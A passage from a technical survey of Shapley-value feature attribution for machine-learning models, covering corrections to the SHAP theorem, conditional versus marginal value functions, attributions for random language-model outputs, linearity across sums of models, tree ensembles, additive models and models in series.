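$$\phi_1 = f_x(\{1,2\}) - f_x(\{2\}) = 3 - 1 = 2$$

This rule satisfies all three of the 2017 properties. The contributions along an order add up to the total, which gives local accuracy. Absent features stay out of the order and get zero, which gives missingness. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, it adds at least as much to the one coalition the rule uses, which gives consistency. Yet the attributions are 2 and 1.

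The supplement's proof is wrong because it swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry already holds. Sundararajan and Najmi had pointed out the error earlier, in an appendix, using the product of three features that all equal 1 as an example. Adding the features in a fixed order gives the last one all the credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third.

The error doesn't change any SHAP values, but it weakens the argument for using them. Local accuracy and consistency alone don't exclude the fixed-order rule, so one must also require that features with equal effects get equal credit.

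### The formula with absent features

The formula printed with Theorem 1 is also wrong:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{z' \subseteq x'} \frac{|z'|!\,(M-|z'|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(z') - f_x(z' \setminus i)\bigr]$$

The weight is the usual one for a coalition that feature $i$ is about to join, but $z'$ already contains $i$ wherever the difference is nonzero. Also, $M$ counts all the features, while the sum covers only coalitions of the features present.

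Van Batenburg shows the effect with three features, the third of which is absent. The output is 0 for the empty coalition, 2 for {1, 2} and 1 for every other coalition. For feature 1, the formula gives {1} a weight of 1/6 and {1, 2} a weight of 1/3. The feature adds 1 in both cases, so its attribution is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Feature 2 also gets 1/2 and feature 3 gets 0, so the attributions sum to 1, although the output is 2. If no feature is absent, the formula is undefined, because the weight of the full coalition contains the factorial of −1.

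The corrected theorem uses only the set $A$ of features that are present in the input. It states that exactly one attribution satisfies local accuracy, missingness, and versions of symmetry and consistency that look only at features and coalitions within $A$. That attribution is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A,\; i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|A|-|S|)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

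for the features in $A$, and zero for the rest. In the example both weights become 1/2, so features 1 and 2 each get 1 and the total is 2, as it should be. The proof treats the present features as players in the game $f_x(S) - f_x(\emptyset)$, matches each property to one of Young's axioms, and then applies Young's theorem.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

The corrected theorem holds for any value function, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show how much the attributions depend on that choice. Their model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, feature 2 always equals feature 1, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The table gives the results for the input (1, 1).

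| Absent features replaced by | Value of ∅ | Value of {1} | Value of {2} | Value of {1, 2} | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional average | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Marginal average | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed reference value of 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Conditional averaging gives feature 2 half the credit, even though the model never uses it. The null player axiom still holds, because feature 2 is not a null player in the conditional game. If $x_2 = 1$, then $x_1 = 1$ too, so conditioning on $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that two functions are involved, the model and the value function. The axioms hold for the value function, but people naturally read them as statements about the model.

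Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model uses only three of its ten features, but conditional averaging gave credit to the other seven too. They computed the conditional averages directly from the data, which causes a further problem. If each of a patient's measurements is unique, any one of them identifies the patient. Whichever feature comes first in an order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. One can treat nearby values as matches, but the attributions then depend on how close the values must be.

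They also report that conditional values violate linearity, which is less convincing. Their example adds a model that depends only on $y$ to one that depends only on $x$. They leave the unused feature out of the game for each separate model but include both features for the sum. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first model, 2 from the second and 13.25 from their sum. The attributions must add up because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

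They propose using fixed reference values and stating the axioms for the model itself. When features can take continuous values, infinitely many methods then satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. The Shapley values are the only method that also satisfies two more conditions, along with some technical ones. The first is that changing units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution.

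A different extra condition leads to integrated gradients, a method that follows the model's slope along a straight line from the reference values to the input. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input (5, 1), with reference values of zero, Shapley values divide the output of 216 into 170 and 46, while integrated gradients give 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi's theorem takes the reference values as given, so it can't show that a fixed reference is better than an average.

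### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal averages by arguing that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations among the real quantities they describe. They argue that we should therefore find the effect of one input by setting it to a value and letting the others vary as they usually do. Setting $x_2$ to 1 inside the model does not change $x_1$, even if the two always agree in the data. Conditional averages instead describe what we would expect after observing that $x_2 = 1$.

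On this view, Lundberg and Lee were right to use marginal averages but wrong to treat them as an approximation of the conditional averages that defined SHAP. They used marginal averages because they were easier to compute. Kjersti Aas and colleagues kept the conditional definition and developed better estimates of those averages, either by fitting a statistical distribution to the features or by giving more weight to similar records. Janzing and colleagues consider such improvements a mistake and note that the SHAP software for decision trees had meanwhile switched to marginal averages.

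Janzing and colleagues also disagree with Sundararajan and Najmi about symmetry. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is either 1 or 2. Feature 1 is 2 in 90% of records, and feature 2 is 2 in half of them. At the input (2, 2), averaging gives feature 1 an attribution of 0.1 and feature 2 an attribution of 0.5. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions explain a departure from the average, and the more unusual value contributes more to it. That seems right, but it means these attributions depend on the data as well as the model, even without conditional averages.

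Marginal averages also come in more than one form. One can take all the absent values from the same record, as Janzing and colleagues do, or draw each value separately. Suppose a model multiplies two features, and half the records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output is 0.5 with whole records and 0.25 with separate draws. The model outputs 1 at the input (1, 1), so the attributions there sum to 0.5 with whole records and 0.75 with separate draws.

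Other researchers want attributions to reflect causes in the world. Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. This drops the symmetry axiom and gives one of the random-order values that Weber had studied. In the copied-feature example with conditional averages, feature 1 gets all the credit if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and feature 2 gets all of it if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, even though the model doesn't use feature 2.

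*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders but changes the value function to what the output would be if someone intervened on the present features in the real world. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, intervening on either feature changes the output, and each gets 0.25. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, intervening on $x_2$ doesn't change the output, so feature 2 gets zero. Both approaches require knowledge of the causal relations, which can't be obtained from the model.

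*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Hugh Chen and three co-authors, including Lundberg and Lee, argued that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values suit questions about how a model behaves, as in credit scoring, while conditional values suit questions about what the data contain, as when biologists look for genes related to a disease.

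Conditional and marginal Shapley values can each mislead a fairness audit. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a model that is required to ignore a certain feature and does so. Conditional values may still give that feature credit, which would wrongly suggest that the model uses it. But if the model uses a close proxy for the feature, the feature's marginal value will be zero, with no sign that the model still gets the forbidden information. An auditor might want to know both whether the model uses the feature and whether it gets the same information through a proxy. For describing what a network computes, however, fixed references and marginal averages are better because they never credit an input that the network ignores.

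### Estimating conditional averages

Many researchers still prefer conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) describes them as the standard choice. In practice, few or no records exactly match the input on the present features, so the averages have to come from a statistical model.

There are two main ways to estimate the model's average output given the present features. Monte Carlo methods estimate the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, draw values from it and average the model's outputs. Regression methods train a second model to predict the first model's output from the present features alone. This works because the conditional average is the prediction with the smallest expected squared error. One can train a separate regression for each coalition, which is usually more accurate, or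 a single regression for all coalitions that also takes a list of the present features as input.

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition was too slow for deep learning, since 14 features already make 16,384 coalitions. Olsen and Christensen avoided this by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training, so the same network can be used for every coalition.

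The true conditional averages are unknown for real data, so the researchers used a measure proposed by Frye and colleagues, the mean squared difference between the model's output and the estimated value of each coalition. Lower values indicate better estimates. On a table of abalone measurements with eight features, TabPFN lowered this measure by about 3% compared with the best earlier method. It took about four minutes on a graphics processor, while the earlier method took almost 12 hours on an ordinary processor. On census data with 14 features, TabPFN was slightly less accurate than the best tree-based methods, but it took three days, while they could take 35.

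The same tests show how much the conventions can differ. The measurements in the abalone data are strongly correlated (0.89 on average), so marginal averages are a poor approximation to conditional ones. Assuming independent features, as the marginal approach in effect does, gave an error of 9.1 on these data, against 1.1 for TabPFN. This doesn't count against marginal averages if they are what one wants to know.

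### When the output is random

Everything so far assumes that a coalition has one fixed value. But a large language model normally samples each word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when the features are parts of a prompt and the value of a coalition is a score for the model's answer.

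Efficiency fails if the program asks the model afresh each time it needs a value. Each coalition's value enters the calculation several times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus sign, and these terms no longer cancel. Suppose that in the running example the value of {1} is 1 or 3 at random instead of always 2. If the program draws a 3 while working on feature 1 and a 1 while working on feature 2, it gets

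$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(3 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 0) = 4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5 - 1) = 2$$

The attributions add up to 6, but the output is 5.

The remedy is to store the first answer for each coalition and reuse it. This fixes a single game, so efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom all hold. It also reduces the number of calls to the model from about $n2^n$ to $2^n$. But the attributions now depend on which answer the program stores. A stored value of 3 gives 4 and 1, and a stored value of 1 gives 3 and 2. Both pairs sum to 5, but neither equals the 3.5 and 1.5 given by the average value. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look less random than it is. They suggest averaging several answers per coalition to reduce the noise. Averaging doesn't restore efficiency by itself, but storing the averages would.

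The other two axioms, symmetry and the null player axiom, need more care than the analysis suggests. It counts them as satisfied even without storage, because a feature gets zero if the recorded scores are exactly the same with and without it. With random answers, the scores will seldom match exactly, even for a sentence that has no effect on the model. Storage doesn't help, since the coalitions with and without the sentence still have separate random answers. The sentence's attribution is zero on average, but in any one calculation it will usually be a small nonzero number.

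In their experiment, GPT-4.1-mini read lists of symptoms and named the most likely disease. Attributions based on stored answers stayed similar to those based on fresh answers, regardless of the number of symptoms. The researchers used a setting that makes the model's answers vary relatively little, so the agreement may be weaker in applications that need more varied text.

A value function can also avoid the randomness by using the probability or logit of a particular answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word before it picks one, and those probabilities are the same each time apart from small rounding errors, so the value function defines an ordinary game. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with fixed references to language models that read financial text, and treats the output as a measure of risk to divide among parts of the text. The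 Shapley values of such a score satisfy the axioms as long as the same text always gets the same score.

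## 2017 to 2025: combining attributions across sums of models

Many models are sums of smaller ones. A random forest averages the outputs of its decision trees, and most neural networks end with a weighted sum. Because the Shapley value is linear, one can explain each part separately and add up the attributions. This makes exact values fast to compute for some kinds of model, and in the simplest kind one can read them off the model's terms.

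### When attributions can be added

Take two models, $f$ and $g$, and combine them into $h(x) = a f(x) + b g(x)$. With fixed reference values, the value of any coalition $S$ is

$$v_h(S) = a f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) + b g(x_S, r_{\bar S}) = a v_f(S) + b v_g(S)$$

The same is true of marginal and conditional averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Every marginal contribution in $h$ is therefore $a$ times the one in $f$ plus $b$ times the one in $g$. The Shapley formula averages marginal contributions with weights that don't depend on the model, so

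$$\phi_i(h) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(g)$$

The running example is the sum of $2x_1 + x_3$ and $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. At the input (1, 1, 0), the first part has attributions (2, 0, 0). The second part's value of 3 comes entirely from the interaction between features 1 and 2, which share it equally, so its attributions are (1.5, 1.5, 0). Adding the two sets of attributions gives (3.5, 1.5, 0), as before.

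The derivation requires both models to have the same input, the same features as players and the same value function. Suppose someone explains the first part with reference values of (0, 0, 0) and the ReLU part with (1, 1, 0). The input equals the second reference, so the ReLU part gets attributions of zero and a constant of 3. The combined attributions are then (2, 0, 0) with a constant of 3, which still add up to 5. But because they mix two references, they match neither the whole network's attributions against the first reference, which are (3.5, 1.5, 0), nor those against the second, which are (0, 0, 0).

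Linearity can also fail if a coalition's value comes from a model retrained on only the coalition's features, as in Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe. The attributions add up only if retraining on the sum of two targets gives the sum of the models retrained on each. Least-squares regression meets this condition because its predictions are a linear function of the targets, but other methods may not. Suppose the features are independent and equally variable, and the training method keeps only the most useful one. It learns $3x_1$ from the target $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and $2x_2$ from the target $2x_2$. But when trained on the sum of the targets, $3x_1 + 4x_2$, it learns $4x_2$ rather than the sum of the two learned models, $3x_1 + 2x_2$.

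The same condition applies to sums over data. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example in which features share the credit for how well a classifier fits two data sets, and their values for the pooled data equal the sum of their values for each set. This holds if the fit is a total over records and each coalition has the same classifier for all the data. If pooling the data means training new classifiers, the values need not add up.

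### Linear models and decision trees

In a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, each term involves one feature. The attribution to feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - r_j)$ with a fixed reference $r$, and $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$ with marginal averages. Lundberg and Lee call the second version Linear SHAP, but they give the constant as $\phi_0 = b$. Local accuracy requires $b + \sum_j w_j \mathbb{E}[x_j]$, which equals $b$ only if the weighted means sum to zero. For the model $2x + 1$ with an average input of 4, an input of 5 gives an output of 11 and an attribution of 2, so the constant must be 9 rather than $b = 1$.

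Linearity saves far more work with tree ensembles. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and ends at a leaf, which holds a number. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, and boosted ensembles add them. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced Tree SHAP, an exact method for these models that computes attributions for each tree separately and adds the results. Lundberg and Lee also built it into the popular package XGBoost.

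A single tree is easier to explain than the ensemble because the route to each leaf involves only a few features. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the coalitions of each size would reach each leaf. For a tree with $L$ leaves and depth $D$, this takes time proportional to $LD^2$, whereas going through every coalition of $M$ features would take time proportional to $L2^M$. The algorithm explained a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

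They also give an example in which an older method fails. One tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average prediction is 20. For a patient with both symptoms, the prediction is 60 above average, and each symptom gets 30. A second tree makes the same predictions but adds 10 for any patient with a cough. This extra term averages 5, so for the same patient it is 5 above its average. By linearity, the attribution for cough rises by 5 to 35.

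The older method, by Ando Saabas, credits each feature with the change in the average prediction where the tree splits on it. The first tree splits on fever first, and the second splits on cough first. The credit for cough therefore falls from 40 to 25, even though the second tree's predictions depend on it more.

The original Tree SHAP doesn't fully meet the condition that all parts share a value function. It estimates conditional averages from the number of training records that pass through each branch, so two trees can give different estimates of the same average. The total is still locally accurate. Using marginal averages over one shared set of records avoids the problem.

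### Ensembles of networks, last layers and class scores

If an ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, its attributions are the averages of theirs. Suppose a second network also outputs 5 for the input (1, 1, 0), with attributions (3, 2, 0). Averaging these with the attributions from the running example gives (3.25, 1.75, 0). The attributions must be for the same quantity that the ensemble averages, so if it averages probabilities, averaging the attributions for logits would be wrong. The rule doesn't apply if the ensemble decides by majority vote.

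A network's last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of hidden units plus a bias. Each hidden unit is a function of the features, so one can find its attributions and multiply them by its weight. In the running example, the ReLU unit outputs 1 and has attributions (0.5, 0.5, 0), which its weight of 3 turns into (1.5, 1.5, 0). ShapNets, a 2021 design built from Shapley values, uses the same rule for its linear layers. Attributing each unit separately doesn't reduce the number of coalitions, because the hidden units are still nonlinear functions of the features, but the same runs of the network can be used for every unit and every class.

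Linearity also makes it possible to explain why a classifier prefers one class to another. If the logit for "cat" has attributions (3.5, 1.5, 0) and the logit for "dog" has (3, 0, 0), the difference between the logits has attributions (0.5, 1.5, 0). Feature 1 contributes most to the cat logit, but feature 2 does more to favour cat over dog. It is often better to explain the difference, because adding the same function to every logit changes each logit's attributions without changing the class probabilities. The added function cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

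Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, prove that when a network has several outputs, the Shapley axioms don't allow a joint attribution that moves credit between related outputs. The uniqueness proof for a single output carries over, except that each interaction is now a list of numbers, one for each output. The attributions for each output are therefore the Shapley values of that output alone.

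Biccari and colleagues also use linearity to show that similar models have similar attributions. Subtracting one model's attributions from another's gives the attributions of the difference between the models. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their attributions for any feature differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. With marginal averages or fixed references, this bound also requires the outputs to be that close on the artificial inputs that mix values from different records.

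They trained networks on 75 measurements from about 16,000 people to predict age, sex and a metabolic risk score. Predicting all three with one network saved computation and still allowed a separate explanation for each. The theorem doesn't guarantee that three separate networks would have the same attributions as the single network, since they may compute different functions.

### Averaging over many references

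The marginal approach with a set of records averages games that each use one record as a fixed reference. By linearity, its Shapley values are the average of the attributions from those games. In the running example, the reference (0, 0, 0) gives (3.5, 1.5, 0) and the reference (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 0, 0). The average is (1.75, 0.75, 0), which matches the marginal values found earlier. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), an exact method for models that multiply functions of single features, averages over records in this way, and the computation it needs is proportional to the number of records.

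Averaging the records first gives a different answer. With the average record, (0.5, 0.5, 0), as the only reference, the attributions are (2.5, 1.5, 0) and the constant is 1 instead of 2.5. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, point out that Deep SHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks from the first SHAP paper, wrongly averaged the records first. This shortcut is valid only for linear models.

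They also show that using a single reference can hide important features. They trained a network to classify small photographs and explained its predictions using an all-black image as the reference. Dark pixels got little credit even where they seemed important, because a pixel that equals its reference always gets zero. Dark pixels got much more credit when they averaged the attributions over 1,000 training images used as references.

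A group of references can also be chosen to suit a particular question. The same researchers explained a network's prediction of 15-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with the whole population, his age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. Neither comparison is more correct, but attributions from the two can't be added together.

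### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, is a constant plus a separate function of each feature:

$$f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

In a neural additive model, each of these functions is a small neural network that reads only one feature. Adding feature $i$ to any coalition changes only $f_i$, and always by the same amount. The Shapley weights sum to 1, so the average of these equal contributions is simply

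$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(r_i)$$

With marginal averages, $f_i(r_i)$ becomes the average of $f_i$ over the data. If the network for age outputs 1.2 for a patient and 0.4 at the reference age, then age has an attribution of 0.8. A single run of the model gives all the attributions, since one can compute the reference terms in advance. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that the calculation is fast for independent features that take discrete values. (Its proof gives the sum of the Shapley weights as $1/n$ instead of 1, but this doesn't affect the conclusion about speed.)

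The raw terms become attributions only after one subtracts the reference terms. For example, adding 5 to the age term and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every prediction the same, and the added 5 cancels when one subtracts the reference age term.

In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal Shapley values recover the terms of a GAM even when its features are correlated. They tested this on census data with the standard Kernel SHAP software, which estimates Shapley values by regression. The estimates for one feature lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve for it. Conditional Shapley values recover the terms only if the features are independent. Otherwise they can give credit to features the model doesn't use, as in the earlier copied-feature example.

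Estimates from a sample of coalitions don't always recover additive terms when the rest of the model is complicated. One reliable method, paired sampling, draws an order of the features, reverses it and averages the two sets of marginal contributions. In the running example, the order 3, 2, 1 gives (5, 0, 0) and its reverse gives (2, 3, 0), so a single pair gives the exact answer, (3.5, 1.5, 0). This works because each member of an interacting pair comes last in one of the two orders. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves a more general result for models with two parts that share no features. If one part contains only single terms and pairs, the method gives exact values for that part, however complicated the other is. The paired version of Kernel SHAP lacks this property because its regression lets errors from the complicated part affect the simple one.

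### Terms with interactions

Many additive models also include terms for pairs of features. Each feature's Shapley value for such a term is the change it causes alone plus half of the interaction between the two features. Take the term $x_1x_2$ at the input (3, 2), with reference values of 1. The term rises from 1 to 6, a change of 5. Feature 1 alone raises it by 2 and feature 2 alone by 1, so the interaction is 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The attributions are 2 + 1 = 3 for feature 1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for feature 2, whereas splitting the whole change equally would give 2.5 each. The calculation needs four evaluations of the term, however many other features the model has.

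With reference values of zero, the same term gives (3, 3), because the product is zero unless both features are present. The two results correspond to two ways of writing the same function:

$$x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1)$$

If we split each term equally among its features, the first form gives (3, 3) and the second gives (3, 2) with a constant of 1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of writing a function as a sum of terms for sets of features corresponds to exactly one value function, provided a coalition's value depends only on the features in it and the full coalition's value is the model's output.

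*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses this for a statistical model that already consists of such terms. It defines a coalition's value as the sum of all terms whose features are present, so it does not need to estimate averages over absent features. The calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of features. However, the attributions depend on how the model divides its output into terms, and that division is as much a choice as a reference value is.

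Splitting interactions also loses information. Bordt and von Luxburg note that Shapley values can't show whether a feature acted alone or with others, and that a feature can get zero because its shares of several interactions cancel out. They propose listing interactions of up to $n$ features separately. For pairs, this is much like the interaction values that Lundberg and colleagues had added to Tree SHAP. Interactions among many features are difficult to estimate. In an artificial test, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated a three-feature interaction precisely, but they could only detect that a seven-feature interaction was present, because a precise estimate would have needed too many samples.

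### InstaSHAP

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, train additive models whose terms give conditional Shapley values even when features are correlated. Ordinary training checks only the complete prediction, so correlated features can trade credit without increasing the error. InstaSHAP hides some of the features during training. Each step takes a record $x$ and a random coalition $S$, adds up only the terms whose features are all in $S$, and compares the total with the coalition's value. Training minimises the average of

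$$\Bigl(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; |T| \le k} f_T(x_T)\Bigr)^2$$

where $f_T$ is the term for a set of features $T$ and $k$ is the size of the largest set allowed. As in Shapley's games, the empty coalition has a value of zero. A coalition of $s$ features out of $n$ is drawn with a probability proportional to $1/\bigl[\binom{n}{s}s(n-s)\bigr]$, which favours very small and very large coalitions.

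If the model has all the terms it needs and fits every coalition perfectly, each term equals an interaction. A feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus an equal share of each larger term that includes it, and one run of the model gives the Shapley values of all features. In practice the fit is approximate. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP, which trains a network to predict another model's Shapley values.

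Enouen and Liu also compared additive models with ordinary neural networks on real data:

| Task | Ordinary network | Additive, single features | Additive, with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree cover (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird families (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

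The bike figures are normalised squared errors, so lower is better, although the paper labels them $R^2$. The way bike demand varies by hour depends on whether it is a working day, which a sum of single-feature terms can't express. For tree cover, the main interaction arises because altitude and soil type carry some of the same information. With interaction terms, the additive models slightly outperformed the networks on both tabular datasets. They remained far behind the networks on bird photographs, even with terms that covered three-by-three blocks of image patches.

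Enouen and Liu conclude that SHAP has the same limits as a GAM with single-feature terms. They prove that Shapley values can settle every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions under the conditional value function. As a practical test, they suggest training a GAM on the same data. If the GAM is as accurate as the network, SHAP explanations can generally be trusted, and if not, they should be treated warily. They take the gap on bird photographs as strong evidence that SHAP oversimplifies the network.

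The theorem is sound, but the practical test is weaker. A GAM can match a network's accuracy while computing a different function, so it is better to train the GAM to copy the network's predictions, which they also suggest. Even a perfect copy isn't enough for conditional values, which can credit a feature that the GAM ignores. Nor does a poor GAM show that the Shapley values are wrong. They can still be the correct shares of one output, though they don't reveal how the features combined. And the attribution for an image patch can depend on the rest of the image, while a single-patch term in a GAM can't, so the accuracy gap doesn't directly measure what the explanation leaves out. (Impossibility results published from 2022 onwards concern the limits of linear attribution methods more generally.)

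### Nonlinear outputs

Linearity doesn't extend to nonlinear functions of a model's output. A classifier with two classes usually turns its logit $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. If the output of the running example is a logit, the coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 |
| {1} | 2 | 0.881 |
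| {2} | 0 | 0.500 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 0.993 |

Feature 1 gets 3.5 of the 5 units of logit, or 70%. It raises the probability by 0.381 when added to the empty coalition and by 0.493 when added to {2}, so its attribution for the probability is 0.437, about 89% of the total change. Feature 2 gets the remaining 0.056. The sigmoid flattens at high logits, so the interaction, which raises the logit from 2 to 5, adds only 0.11 to the probability.

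Both answers are correct, but they divide different quantities. For the same reason, an additive model with a sigmoid at the end gives exact attributions for its logit but not for its probability. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest that non-specialists may find probabilities easier to understand. Logits are more convenient for combining attributions across the parts of a model.

A model's loss, which measures its error on a record, is also a nonlinear function of its output and needs its own attributions. Chen and colleagues changed the units of weight from kilograms to pounds in some of the test data for another mortality model. For people who had died, attributions for the loss showed that weight was causing errors, which was harder to see from attributions for the output. Attributions for the loss didn't show the problem clearly for people who had survived, because a higher weight made the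 model more confident in the correct prediction.

### Models in series

The sigmoid is a simple case of models in series, where one model's output becomes another's input. A bank, for example, might combine its own data with a fraud score and a credit score from other companies' models. Chen and colleagues work backwards through such a series. They first attribute the final output to the inputs of the last model, then divide each score's attribution among that score's own features, in proportion to the features' attributions for the score. Software repeats this for each reference record and averages the results.

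For one reference, the credit that reaches feature $i$ through a score $s$ is

$$\phi_i(s)\,\frac{\psi_s}{s(x) - s(r)}$$

where $\psi_s$ is the credit for the score in the final model. The attributions $\phi_i(s)$ add up to $s(x) - s(r)$, so the features together receive exactly $\psi_s$. Repeating the argument for each model in the series shows that the total stays the same all the way back to the original features.

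The attributions add up to the correct total, but the individual shares may be wrong. In the sigmoid example, the rule attributes the whole 0.493 rise in probability to the logit and divides it in the same proportions as the logit, 70% and 30%, which gives 0.345 and 0.148. The exact Shapley values are 0.437 and 0.056. The rule can't account for the sigmoid having flattened out by the time the interaction acts.

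Chen and colleagues say that the rule is exact if every model is linear, but as written it can be wrong when a score equals its reference. The formula would then divide by zero, so they set the result to zero. For example, suppose the score is $x_1 - x_2$ and the final output is three times the score. At the input (1, 1), with reference values of zero, the correct attributions are (3, −3), but the rule gives (0, 0).

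The rule is attractive mainly because it is fast and lets each company keep its model private. The bank sends each company the credit for its score, and the company returns the shares for the original features. The bank and the companies only need to agree on the reference records. In a simulation with real loan data, the method ran several orders of magnitude faster than the best general estimators. When the researchers hid the features with the largest attributions, the predictions changed by similar amounts under all of these methods. The researchers still recommend exact methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, because their rule isn't guaranteed to satisfy the axioms.

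### Objections to additivity for models

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that additivity has no clear justification unless the model is additive. They say the sum of two games isn't especially meaningful, and they cite a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient". Their main example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero. Any coalition missing at least one feature has an expected output of zero, so every feature gets $f(x)/d$. If the inputs are 100 and 2, the output is 200 and each feature gets 100, despite the difference in size.

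Efficiency and symmetry alone require an equal split here, because the game has only one interaction, so additivity isn't responsible for the result. The equal split also has a reasonable interpretation, because replacing either feature with its average removes the whole output. With reference values of 1 instead of 0, the attributions would be 148.5 and 50.5. The example shows that Shapley values don't measure sensitivity, since raising the second input by one unit adds 100 to the output, while raising the first by the same amount adds only 2.

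Kumar and colleagues concede that additive models need the additivity axiom. Without it, one could divide the output equally among all features that aren't null, and we would learn almost nothing about a linear model. This rule also makes the explanation depend on how one divides up the model. Applied to the whole running example, it gives (2.5, 2.5, 0). If we apply it to $2x_1 + x_3$ and the ReLU term separately and add the results, we get (3.5, 1.5, 0). Additivity guarantees the same answer either way. This is a good reason to require it for ensembles and networks, which add up the outputs of their parts.

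A critic could reply that one should always explain the model as a whole. Young's theorem is a better defence of Shapley values against this objection because it doesn't assume additivity. Anyone who rejects additivity for a complete model must also reject one of Young's axioms. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020) uses these axioms for classifiers.

*Feature Importance* (2023) rejects the efficiency axiom, asking why importance should add up to a total when features interact. That is a fair question about importance in general, but if the aim is to divide a single output, the shares have to add up to it. The paper also asks why the axioms should refer to every possible subset of features, a question that is harder to answer for a network that never receives most of those subsets in use.

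Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms can work against feature selection. Suppose features A and B are copies, and a model with either or both scores 10 points above chance. Feature C adds 6 points to any model. The Shapley values are 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. Someone who can use only one feature would choose C by this ranking, although A or B alone would give a better model. The values correctly divide the 16 points that all three features achieve together, but the best single feature depends only on what each achieves alone.

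## 2016 to 2026: attributing a trained network's output and checking the result

Linearity makes exact attributions quick to compute when the parts of a model are simple, like the trees in a forest. In an ordinary network each hidden unit depends on many features, so people usually approximate the attributions. Some methods pass credit backwards through the layers. Others fit a linear model to the outputs for a sample of coalitions, or train a second network to predict the attributions. Most of these methods make the attributions add up to the right total, but that is only weak evidence that the individual attributions are right.

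### DeepLIFT

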